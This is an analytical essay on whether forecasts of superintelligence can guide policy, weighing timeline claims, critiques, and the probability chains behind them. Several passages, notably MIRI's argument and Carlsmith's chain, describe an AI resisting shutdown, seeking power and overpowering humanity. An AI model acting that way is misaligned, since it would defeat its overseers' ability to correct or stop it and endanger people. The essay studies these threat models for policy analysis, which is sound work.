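# Whether forecasts of superintelligence can guide policy

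## What is being predicted, and the objection to acting on it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but some researchers, including several at companies trying to, expect it within years. Some of them want governments to act on that expectation now. Critics object that the forecasts rest on assumptions too uncertain to justify a policy. Both sides use some terms loosely, so definitions come first.

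Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, a lower bar than superintelligence. Definitions vary, and a forecast's date depends on which one the forecaster picks. A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over when a stated AI capability will arrive. Someone who gives "a 50% chance by 2028" has named one point on that distribution. The other 50% covers the chance that the capability arrives later or never.

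Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which then build better ones themselves. In *What comes after AGI?* (2026), the Google DeepMind researcher Tim Genewein lists it as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, along with larger models with more data, new technical paradigms, and better coordination among many AI agents. Recursive self-improvement might produce an intelligence explosion, which is rapid, accelerating growth in capability. But the process can stall when developers lack reliable ways to evaluate each new system, according to Mediafax's *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență”*, a Romanian account of Genewein's essay. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, identify the historian Henry Adams as a forerunner of the idea of runaway acceleration. In the 1900s, Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate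 of coal extraction to a general law of progress, and expected the curve to go vertical by 2025.

The US government now uses a term that looks like "superintelligence" but has a quite different meaning. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" in reports and public communications, but the new term keeps the old statutory definition of AI for now, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains. A federal paper on Super Intelligence may therefore be about ordinary AI, such as software that sorts job applications.

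### Similar dates for different events

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, distinguishes three levels of AI. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including rare feats such as devising a new scientific theory or composing a symphony, and superintelligence goes beyond that. In December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg gave a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it. Legg had earlier described a practical test to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. The machine takes a wide range of cognitive tests, and it counts as AGI once people who try can no longer find a task on which it falls below human performance. In September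 2026 Legg was still comfortable with the 50% figure and thought it premature for executives at Nvidia and OpenAI to claim that AGI was already here, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, sets the bar for AGI much higher. At Davos in January 2026, he said AGI would need every cognitive capability that humans have. It would have to come up with something like general relativity or a new genre of art, not just solve an open mathematical problem, and he added the physical skill of an athlete. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, reprints these remarks. Later that year, Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, according to the interview in Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*.

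The two forecasts both give dates around 2028, but for different levels on Legg's scale. Legg gives even odds of minimal AGI around then, while Hassabis now expects full AGI in 2028 or 2029. In December 2025 their forecasts for full AGI were close, even though their headline dates were years apart. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* recounts that Hassabis was then still giving five to ten years, which comes to 2030–2035, and Legg's figures at that time put full AGI at roughly 2031–2034. Unless Legg has also shortened the gap between minimal and full AGI since then, the two now disagree about when full AGI will arrive.

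The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, forecasts something different. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concentrated on the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. They all think it will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. The group chose this milestone because a system that does AI research could start recursive self-improvement even if it was bad at other things. They also forecast a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is much closer to superintelligence in the sense used here.

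Some disagreements remain even when people use the same definition. Marcus accepts Hassabis's strict definition of AGI and concluded in June 2026 that nobody will reach it this decade. That dispute is about how the technology will develop.

### Four questions under one heading

"Superintelligence is coming" can answer any of four questions: whether superintelligence is possible, when it will arrive, how fast AI will be improving around that point, and what superintelligence will do to society.

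People can answer these questions in almost any combination. Someone may think superintelligence is physically possible but two centuries away. Someone else may expect it in 2030 after steady progress, without an intelligence explosion, so that institutions have time to see it coming. In 1983 Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer and computer scientist whom Fisher and Severini discuss, was more confident that a technological break with the human past would come than about how it would happen. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more cautious. He thought superintelligence would arrive only if present trends in technology continued and it proved feasible, and he considered both likely but neither certain.

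Legg and Hassabis forecast when AGI will arrive. Lifland and colleagues forecast both when and how fast, because they think the arrival of the automated researcher changes the speed of everything after it. Fisher and Severini divide the question about society into whether AGI will transform it at all and whether the transformation will be good or bad, and observe that public debate tends to skip to the second. They also argue that much of the disagreement over transformation comes from non-technical beliefs about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, what time frame suits a prediction, and what path technology follows over the long run. This argument applies more strongly to sweeping claims about the century than to claims about what AI will do inside a company next year, which measurement can do more to settle.

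People who give timelines for superintelligence may be predicting different events. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists some of them: a system with certain capabilities exists, it has some effect in the physical world, humans drop out of the loop in AI research, human decisions can no longer change the outcome, an AI takeover becomes visible, or everyone is dead. A government should plan around the date after which its decisions stop mattering, which could fall well before any effect that the public would notice.

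### Randomness, ignorance and Frank Knight

Two people can give the same probability for different reasons. A commuter who has taken the same bus for years may put the chance of one coming in the next ten minutes at 50%, because it does so on half of all mornings. A visitor at a stop in a strange town, with no timetable and unsure whether the route still runs, may also say 50%. Randomness causes the uncertainty of the commuter, who knows the chances but not the outcome. This is called aleatoric uncertainty. The visitor's uncertainty is epistemic, which means it comes from not knowing how the process works. Another year of commuting would not help the commuter predict tomorrow's bus, but a passer-by could tell the visitor that the route has closed, which would lower the visitor's estimate to nearly zero.

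The American economist Frank Knight made a related distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for chances that people can measure, either by reasoning, as with a fair die, or by counting many similar cases. "Uncertainty" meant situations too unlike any others to be counted this way. A champagne maker cannot tell which bottles will burst but knows what share will, and can treat the loss as a regular business cost. Someone starting a kind of business that nobody has tried before has no such figure to use.

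Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty differs from the one between randomness and ignorance. A doctor may not know why a drug fails in a third of patients and still know from records that it does. The doctor is ignorant of the mechanism but can measure the risk. A case is uncertain in Knight's sense when there is neither a mechanism to reason from nor a record of past cases to count.

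The arrival of superintelligence looks like a case of Knight's uncertainty because there is no record of it happening before. But some of the factors behind it, such as companies' spending on computing, have long records. A single probability that superintelligence will arrive by some year combines the two, and readers cannot tell how much of it rests on each.

### O'Shaughnessy's argument

*How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy 2023), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is a clear early statement of the case against basing policy on such forecasts. Matt O'Shaughnessy was then a visiting fellow there with a background in machine learning. When the commentary appeared in September 2023, the British prime minister had spoken of "superintelligent" AI, the subject had come up at the UN Security Council, and Britain was about to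 host a global summit on AI safety. O'Shaughnessy concedes that nobody can conclusively prove or disprove that superintelligence will exist, and that policymakers are familiar with similar problems, such as predicting whether China will invade Taiwan. With AI, though, leaders are less equipped to judge the claims, and the media and investors reward hype.

On this account, the urgency rests on a chain of assumptions. One is that more data and computing power will keep producing better systems, as they had in the years before 2023. O'Shaughnessy answers that many trends in machine learning have been short-lived. Sam Altman of OpenAI had remarked that training of the company's next model might not begin for "some time", which O'Shaughnessy cites as a sign that OpenAI needed new technical breakthroughs first.

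Even if the trend can continue technically, developers must still find the data and the money. They might use up the high-quality text available online. To pay for training, they had already struck deals with the largest cloud companies and changed their business models, and rising costs would be hard to sustain if investors' enthusiasm faded.

The most serious doubt is whether current methods generalise. In 2023, systems that reproduce statistical relationships in huge datasets made up basic facts, answered simple prompts unreliably and handled unfamiliar events badly. O'Shaughnessy writes that many computer scientists thought reliable systems would take fundamental breakthroughs, which may never come however much anyone spends. An impressive result on one task also doesn't imply general ability. Generative AI had stunned experts with creative work, while massive investment in self-driving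 cars had yet to pay off, and O'Shaughnessy expected emotional intelligence and leadership to be harder still.

O'Shaughnessy sees AI as an evolution rather than a coming revolution, one more stage in the decades-long growth of the role of mathematics and data in daily life. In this view, questions about the values embedded in language models resemble older ones about how social media platforms select content, and crime forecasting by AI repeats the known flaws of predictive policing. O'Shaughnessy then asks policymakers three questions.

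- Are superintelligence concerns diverting resources from concrete problems? The voluntary commitments that the White House had just negotiated with AI companies covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and so, O'Shaughnessy argues, largely let the companies off the hook for the products they were selling.
- Are poorly understood concerns justifying costly measures? A belief that superintelligence is imminent could tip decisions on chip exports to China towards extremes. A licence requirement before anyone trains an advanced model would burden small firms and open-source developers.
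- Are the concerns shutting people out? Urgency moves AI into forums such as the National Security Council and the G7, where civil society groups, marginalised people and less powerful countries have little say.

Events since 2023 have gone against several of the technical doubts, but the questions to policymakers do not depend on them. A legislature has limited time whether superintelligence is near or far, and a forecaster who is right about the date can still support a bad licensing scheme. The gap in the argument is that O'Shaughnessy considers the harm of acting on a forecast that turns out wrong, but not the harm of ignoring one that turns out right. The sharpest criticism in the commentary is also aimed at measures that address *only* speculative superintelligence concerns, so most of it would not apply to an audit that also catches faults in today's products. O'Shaughnessy ends by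 acknowledging that evidence for superintelligence may yet emerge, so the judgement is based on the evidence of 2023 and is open to revision.

### Three claims that can come apart

O'Shaughnessy calls the assumptions uncertain and questionable. A harder version of the objection adds that nobody can put reliable numbers on them, and then draws a general rule. Taken apart, it consists of three claims:

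1. Forecasts of superintelligence rest on assumptions.
2. Those assumptions resist quantification.
3. Forecasts that resist quantification should not guide policy.

The conclusion that governments should set the forecasts aside needs all three, and each could be true while the others are false.

Forecasts of superintelligence rest on assumptions, but so do a pension fund's projections. It is more useful to identify which assumptions a given forecast depends on and how much its predicted date would change if one of them were wrong.

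Some of the assumptions behind these forecasts are easier to quantify than others. A company's spending on chips can be measured, but there is no obvious way to put a number on whether a system that excels on tests would do equally well at running a research programme. People have only started to estimate other quantities, such as how much AI already speeds up AI research. Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast mainly because of one such estimate. A critic can fairly reply that an estimate with a wide margin of error, from one company over a short period, is weak evidence for predicting a date.

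The rule about policy, by contrast, is a claim about what governments ought to do, and no measurement can establish it. O'Shaughnessy's own comparison counts against the strict version of the rule, because governments prepare for an invasion of Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is. Defenders of the forecasts can add that a government that ignores them is still betting that it has time. Zvi asks for plans that work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027. In his view, a plan is bad if it assumes that superintelligence cannot arrive that year, or if it assumes that it will and has no fallback.

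The critics' best reply is that a probability put together from guesses can look like a measurement by the time it reaches a minister, and that the people guessing often have a stake in the answer. Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis has acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. That does not make the dates insincere, but an official should ask how a forecaster reached a date before relying on it.

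The dispute has become pressing because the predicted dates now fall within the terms of governments in office, and because the forecasters are talking directly to lawmakers. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. Six weeks later, he and the group's other forecasters called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, a far more demanding request than anything O'Shaughnessy was weighing in 2023. The US administration has also set up an interagency "Super Intelligence Force", announced on 4 October. It is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of that announcement, or by the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

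A reader who has to take a position can test the claims in the order listed. The reader can start by writing down what a particular forecast assumes, then ask whether anyone has measured each assumption, whether the models and experts that fill the gaps deserve trust, and how similar forecasts have turned out. The question of what governments should do without good numbers comes last because its difficulty depends on how many assumptions still lack a number and whether the policy at issue needs those numbers.

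## Laying out the assumptions a forecast depends on

The core argument for superintelligence is about sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated to 1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and human intelligence would be left far behind. Good thought people would need to invent nothing after the first such machine, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) quotes.

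In this passage, Good did not explain why each machine should improve on the last by enough to matter, or estimate how long each generation would take. Later authors tried to fill those gaps, and their attempts showed which assumptions the argument depends on.

### Three later versions

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated the argument as premises so that a critic could see which one to deny. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

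1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers says each premise holds only "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of will to build such systems, or deliberate prevention. The main support for the first premise is the argument that the brain is a machine which people will eventually be able to simulate. The third premise rests on his "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a designer that is 10% more intelligent always builds a successor that is at least 10% more intelligent, the sequence of improvements continues.

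Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Someone can accept all three premises of his argument and still have no reason to expect superintelligence by 2030. The dates in current forecasts come from other evidence.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) offered a way to think about speed. Bostrom divides the effort going into improving a system, called optimization power, by the difficulty of each further improvement, called recalcitrance:

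Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Suppose human effort alone would double a system's intelligence every 18 months. At some point the system starts to contribute as much effort as the people do, and its contribution then grows in proportion to its intelligence. Suppose also that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that doubling intelligence makes the next improvement half as hard. If intelligence *I* is 1 when the system's effort first matches the people's, then d*I*/d*t* = *k*(1 + *I*)*I*, where *k* is ln 2 ÷ 18 per month. From that point, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold by about month 18. The equation gives infinite intelligence at exactly month 18, though physical limits would stop the growth before then.

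The result depends heavily on recalcitrance. If the system does all the work of improving itself and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is only exponential. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the system improves at a constant rate, without an intelligence explosion.

*The Problem* (2025) is a current version of the argument from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI for two decades. It covers both how superintelligence might arise and what it would do. It first argues that AI progress won't stop at the human level. In Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power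 by connecting more chips. The paper presents self-improvement as an additional reason, so refuting the intelligence explosion would not refute this step.

MIRI next argues that a superintelligence would pursue goals, because to finish a long task in an unpredictable world, a system has to keep steering towards a result despite obstacles, as a chess program does. People who try to shut it down or change its goal would then be obstacles. MIRI also argues that developers can't reliably choose the goal, because they train networks on visible behaviour and have no method for installing or checking an inner aim. Finally, MIRI argues that a superintelligence with the wrong goal would win a conflict with people. It suggests picturing, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people, or about two hundred years of thinking every week.

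### The seven assumptions

Together, these arguments depend on seven assumptions. The table shows what would count as evidence for or against each one, and whether anyone can yet collect that evidence.

| Assumption | What would count as evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Capability trends continue | New models' results against the earlier trend; a plateau lasting several generations would count against it | Measurable now |
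| AI can take over AI research | The share of research that AI completes without direction; how much a laboratory slows down without it | Measurable now for single tasks, later for the whole job |
| Returns to research stay high enough | How much AI software improves for each doubling of research effort, including after AI does most of the work | Rough estimates now, measurable later |
| Compute, data and experiments do not become the limit | Supplies of chips, power and data; whether extra AI researchers still speed things up when computing power is fixed | Supplies measurable now, their effect later |
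| Skill on checkable tasks carries over to open-ended ones | Blind expert review of complete projects that AI has chosen and carried out | Measurable now, though reviewers will disagree |
| Capability turns into power over the world | The delay between an AI result and its use; how well institutions resist manipulation and attack | Mostly judgement |
| The system's aims are not reliably ours | Tests of current systems; whether good behaviour survives new situations and real opportunities to misbehave | Judgement, informed by tests |

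Few forecasts depend on every assumption in the table. A forecast that superintelligence will arrive soon does not depend on the last two, about power and aims, because a system can exist without ruling anything or wanting to. A forecast that it will arrive after decades of steady human research does not depend on the assumption that AI takes over the research. A forecast that people will lose control does depend on the assumptions about power and aims, which are the hardest to measure. MIRI argues that aims are hard to measure because a system with no chance of taking over is in a different situation from one that has a chance, so good behaviour in the first situation is little evidence of good behaviour in the second. If MIRI is right, the decisive test would have to give a system a real chance of taking over, so it can't be run safely. Reassuring results from other tests would not count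 for much, which makes this part of MIRI's position hard to refute.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026), which sets out the same four routes to superintelligence as Genewein's essay, pairs each bottleneck in computing power and data with something that might relieve it. This addresses two of O'Shaughnessy's worries. AI systems can generate new training data through simulation and practice if text runs out, and revenue from AI might cover the rising costs. The time experiments take is harder to get around, because even a digital researcher running at superhuman speed has to wait for a large training run to finish. Chip factories also take time to build. The paper leaves open how important each of these bottlenecks is.

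The assumption that rapid AI progress will extend to open-ended tasks deserves more attention than it usually gets. A programmer can run tests to see whether code passes, but a researcher may not learn for years whether a question was worth asking. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), Kaj Sotala reviewed research on human experts and found that practice builds skill only where feedback is good. Weather forecasters and chess masters become reliably good, while clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts often don't, despite long experience. If the same holds for AI, rapid progress in mathematics and coding may not carry over to choosing research problems or running a government.

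The evidence so far is thin but favours the doubters. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. They plan to repeat the tests with better models. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, also lists research taste and the choice of problems among the abilities that current systems lack. It adds that none of the sceptical results limits what AI can achieve while people choose the direction. A laboratory could therefore speed up its research a great deal while people still choose the problems.

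### Thorstad on growth

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), challenges the assumptions about returns and bottlenecks. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that AI may approach the human level, but gives five reasons to doubt that self-improving AI will then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

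- The claim is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence. Fast growth usually levels off. A famous model from 1960 implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.
- Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded over forty new drugs approved in the US. By the 2000s it yielded less than one.
- A single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest can't be sped up, the whole goes only ten times faster.
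- Physical limits bite. The best transistors are only about ten times the diameter of an atom, and new chip factories cost billions.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains.

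Thorstad then shows that Chalmers and Bostrom offer little against this. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with one comparison: Alan Turing was a somewhat better designer than the average person and designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. This single case comes from the start of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it can't show that returns hold up over many rounds of improvement. Bostrom infers falling recalcitrance from Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, by assuming that roughly constant effort produced it. But recalcitrance was rising, since the research effort needed to sustain the doublings grew eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

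This is a strong case against the two arguments, but it doesn't settle what will happen. The same history of chips shows that progress can continue at full speed if research effort grows fast enough. The chip industry increased effort by hiring people and spending money, but in AI research, better AI could itself supply the effort. Progress would then depend on whether AI gets better at research faster than the problems get harder. Economists can express this as the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times AI software performance doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If *r* is above 1, progress can speed up even though each idea is harder to find than the last, as long as computing power and experiments keep up. Thorstad is right that nobody has shown *r* would stay above 1 for long, but people can try to estimate it, and the first measurements of AI speeding up research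 are relevant to that estimate.

The point about linear gains is also weaker than it looks, because chess and Go ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds of winning by about ten, so a linear rise in ratings means an exponential rise in those odds.

A defender can also accept that individual intelligence will grow slowly and rely instead on the number of systems. *From AGI to ASI* describes millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, and says it is hard to deny that together they would amount to superintelligence. This scenario doesn't require a machine a thousand times more intelligent than Einstein, but it does require enough chips and power, so Thorstad's bottlenecks still apply.

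Some sceptics appeal to the historical record instead. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) points out that in the sixty years since Good's paper, no system has shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement without human help. That counts against the dates early proponents gave. As Chalmers notes, Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that the explosion would come by 2021. The record is weaker evidence against the mechanism they proposed, because Good's loop begins only once a machine outdoes the best human designers, and for most of those sixty years no machine came close. Yudkowsky later wrote in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that how much intelligence a machine would gain by working on its own improvement is an open problem.

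### Narayanan and Kapoor on incoherence and institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and they expect its largest effects to take decades.

Chalmers had already pointed out that the argument depends on intelligence being a real property on which people can rank very different systems. Phrases such as "a thousand times more intelligent" make sense only on a scale with a zero and a unit, and nobody has such a scale. The comparison with a mouse has the same problem. But superintelligence as defined at the outset doesn't require a single scale, because judges can compare a system with the best humans one task at a time. People will disagree about which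 tasks to include and what "much better" means, but that makes the definition vague rather than incoherent. The objection is more serious for Bostrom's equation, which treats intelligence as one quantity that can double.

The argument about institutions doesn't depend on the definition. Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen, and a breakthrough in methods can take decades to result in widely used products. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which were transformative but took effect gradually as people changed how they worked. They expect controlling AI to become a growing share of people's work as it advances.

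Kapoor and colleagues restated this position in November 2026 and conceded more about the technology. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to want to measure it. But they still think the pace of human and organisational change will determine how fast society changes. In their example from medicine, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulation. They want to know how to make trials faster, rather than treat the delay as fixed or irrelevant.

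MIRI accepts part of this. A car that goes a hundred times faster doesn't make a shopping trip a hundred times faster, because traffic and time in the shop still slow it down. But MIRI argues that a fast thinker would arrange its work to need fewer slow steps. Designers of space probes, for whom every test is expensive, plan carefully and run cheap simulations, and a superintelligence could approach every project that way. It could also favour very small machines or engineered microorganisms, which can run experiments much faster than anything on a human scale.

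How far this answers Narayanan and Kapoor depends on whose approval is needed. A hospital has to approve a new drug before its patients benefit, and a court has to accept an AI's legal work. An AI company needs nobody's approval to use its own system for research, unless a law requires it. A criminal using AI, or an AI system acting against its developer's wishes, would act without approval. Slow institutions are therefore a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden economic growth, but they give much less protection against fast progress inside a laboratory or against an attack.

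Even then, the attacker has to succeed. Sotala discusses the argument that intelligence brings diminishing benefits because small errors in prediction accumulate and looking further ahead takes exponentially more data and computation. Sotala accepts these limits but sees no reason to think that people are close to them. In a forecasting tournament, the best amateurs beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. This shows that it is possible to predict somewhat better than the ordinary expert, but not that a superintelligence could plan the takeover of a country, for which it would have no practice and little feedback.

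### Multiplying the steps

An obvious way to use a list of assumptions is to give each a probability and multiply. With seven assumptions at 90% each, the chance that all hold is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. At 80% each it is 21%, and at 60% it is 3%. Someone who finds every assumption more likely than not can therefore still think the conclusion very unlikely, and two people who differ modestly on each assumption can reach very different overall probabilities.

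Joseph Carlsmith used this method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) to estimate the risk of catastrophe by 2070. His argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy, and that make plans and understand how gaining power would help them. He gives each step in the argument a probability that assumes all the earlier steps have come true.

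| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This ends with nearly all of humanity permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
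| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

Carlsmith's first step covers most of the assumptions about capability, and the later steps expand on those about aims and power. His estimate does not depend on an intelligence explosion, so someone who rejects explosive growth, as Thorstad does, still has to answer the argument. Thorstad replies that without an explosion it is harder to show that AI could overpower everyone, and that slower progress gives people more time to respond.

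Carlsmith's 5% estimate was never firm. Low and high guesses for the steps gave totals from about 1% to 40%, and his own central estimate varied from 1% to 10% depending on his mood and which considerations were most on his mind. By May 2022 it had risen above 10%. The breakdown is more useful than the total because a critic can, for example, accept the first two steps and put the third at 10%.

### Where the multiplication goes wrong

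Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one takes the earlier steps as given, and people find that hard to do. Suppose each of seven steps looks 60% likely, but all of them depend on whether current AI methods generalise well. There is an even chance that they do, in which case each step is 95% likely. If they don't, each is 25% likely. The average for any one step is still 60%, but the chance of all seven is about 35%, not the 3% that comes from multiplying the 60% figures together. The assumptions in the table are linked in this way. For example, a system able to do open-ended research would also be better at finding ways round a shortage of data.

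Dividing a claim into more steps also tends to lower the product of their probabilities, because people hesitate to write 98% or 99% for any step. Carlsmith recognised this problem and tried a version with three steps, which also came out at about 5%, but this was not an independent check because Carlsmith already had the first answer in mind. In a discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith added that refusing to break a claim down can hide how many things must all be true.

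*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith's framing lists what has to go wrong, when one could equally list what has to go right for the world to be safe. If safety needed five things, each 80% likely given the ones before, the chance of getting all five would be 33%, leaving a 67% chance of falling short. Neither framing is neutral, so anyone who gets a low probability by multiplying the steps in one list should also try the opposite list and check whether the two answers are compatible.

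There may also be several routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith describes the 5% as a lower bound because AI could seize power even if some steps in the argument are false. Having several routes could make superintelligence much more likely. If each of the four routes in *From AGI to ASI* had a 30% chance of working, and they were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be 76%. They aren't independent, because they all need chips, money and the absence of a ban, so the chance would be somewhere between 30% and 76%.

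The last difficulty is that the probabilities themselves are uncertain. Suppose a forecast depends on two steps, each equally likely to have a true probability of 10% or 90%. Multiplying the averages gives 50% × 50%, or 25%. The four possible combinations give 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%, which also average 25%, but the typical value is 9% because one low probability makes the product small even when the other is high.

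An entrant in an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropy, applied this to a chain adapted from Carlsmith's. The entrant asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each step. When the entrant ignored the spread in their answers, the estimated risk of catastrophe from AI that people could not control was 18.7%. The entrant then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked one person's answer at random for every step and multiplied the answers together. The geometric mean of these results, an average that very low values pull down sharply, was about 1.6%. About half the results were below 3%, and around one in twenty were 50% or more.

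For a decision about a single event, the probability to use is the ordinary average over the possibilities. In these simulations that average stayed near the Future Fund's own estimate of 15%, so the 1.6% is not a corrected probability of catastrophe. Picking answers at random also mixes the answers of people who were optimistic or pessimistic throughout, which removes the correlation between steps. The exercise does show that an average of about 15% is consistent with two very different situations, one with little danger and one with a great deal, and that finding out which is real would be more useful than refining the average. Among the steps leading to loss of control, answers about whether people could contain a misbehaving system best distinguished the two. That question is part of the assumption that capability turns into power, which still rests mostly on judgement.

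## Testing the assumption that AI will speed up its own development

Nearly all forecasts that put superintelligence within a few years assume that AI will take over AI research and speed it up. Without that speedup, progress depends on how many people companies can hire and how much computing power they can buy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compiles estimates that staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that the computing power used in training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Limited electricity and capital will eventually slow that growth. A forecaster who expects people to keep doing the research can still expect superintelligence one day, but has little reason to expect it by 2028. For this reason, Lifland and colleagues built their forecast around the Superhuman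 AI Researcher. They shortened their timeline in November 2026, largely because of one outside assessment of a single company.

Experts disagree about what AI's growing part in AI research means. *When AI Builds AI*, which came out of a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some observers see a step towards full automation and others see a mundane extension of existing software tools. Both descriptions could fit what happens in a laboratory today. The two groups disagree about whether better tools will make the tools themselves improve faster, and some short algebra shows what that depends on.

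### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

Software performance here means how much useful work a fixed stock of chips can do, which increases as methods improve. Performance *A* is proportional to *I*^*r*, where *I* is cumulative research input (all the effort since the field began) and *r* is the returns to research.

Each doubling of *A* then requires *I* to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so the new research needed also grows by that factor from one doubling to the next. At *r* = 1, each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before, and at *r* = 0.5 it takes four times as much. A research team of fixed size would therefore need two or four times as long for each doubling as for the previous one.

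Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Every doubling of performance also doubles the research that the AI gets through in a month, which halves the time. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the rest follow:

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
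|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 2 months | 38 months |
| 1.0 | the same | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 29 months | 148 months |

Ten doublings multiply performance by 1,024. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that software improved by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, measured by the drop in computing needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. The table therefore shows how long AI researchers might take to repeat roughly the last seven years of software progress. A human team of fixed size, starting from the same six-month doubling with *r* at 1.2, would need more than two hundred years for ten doublings. Companies have so far avoided that slowdown by adding people and chips.

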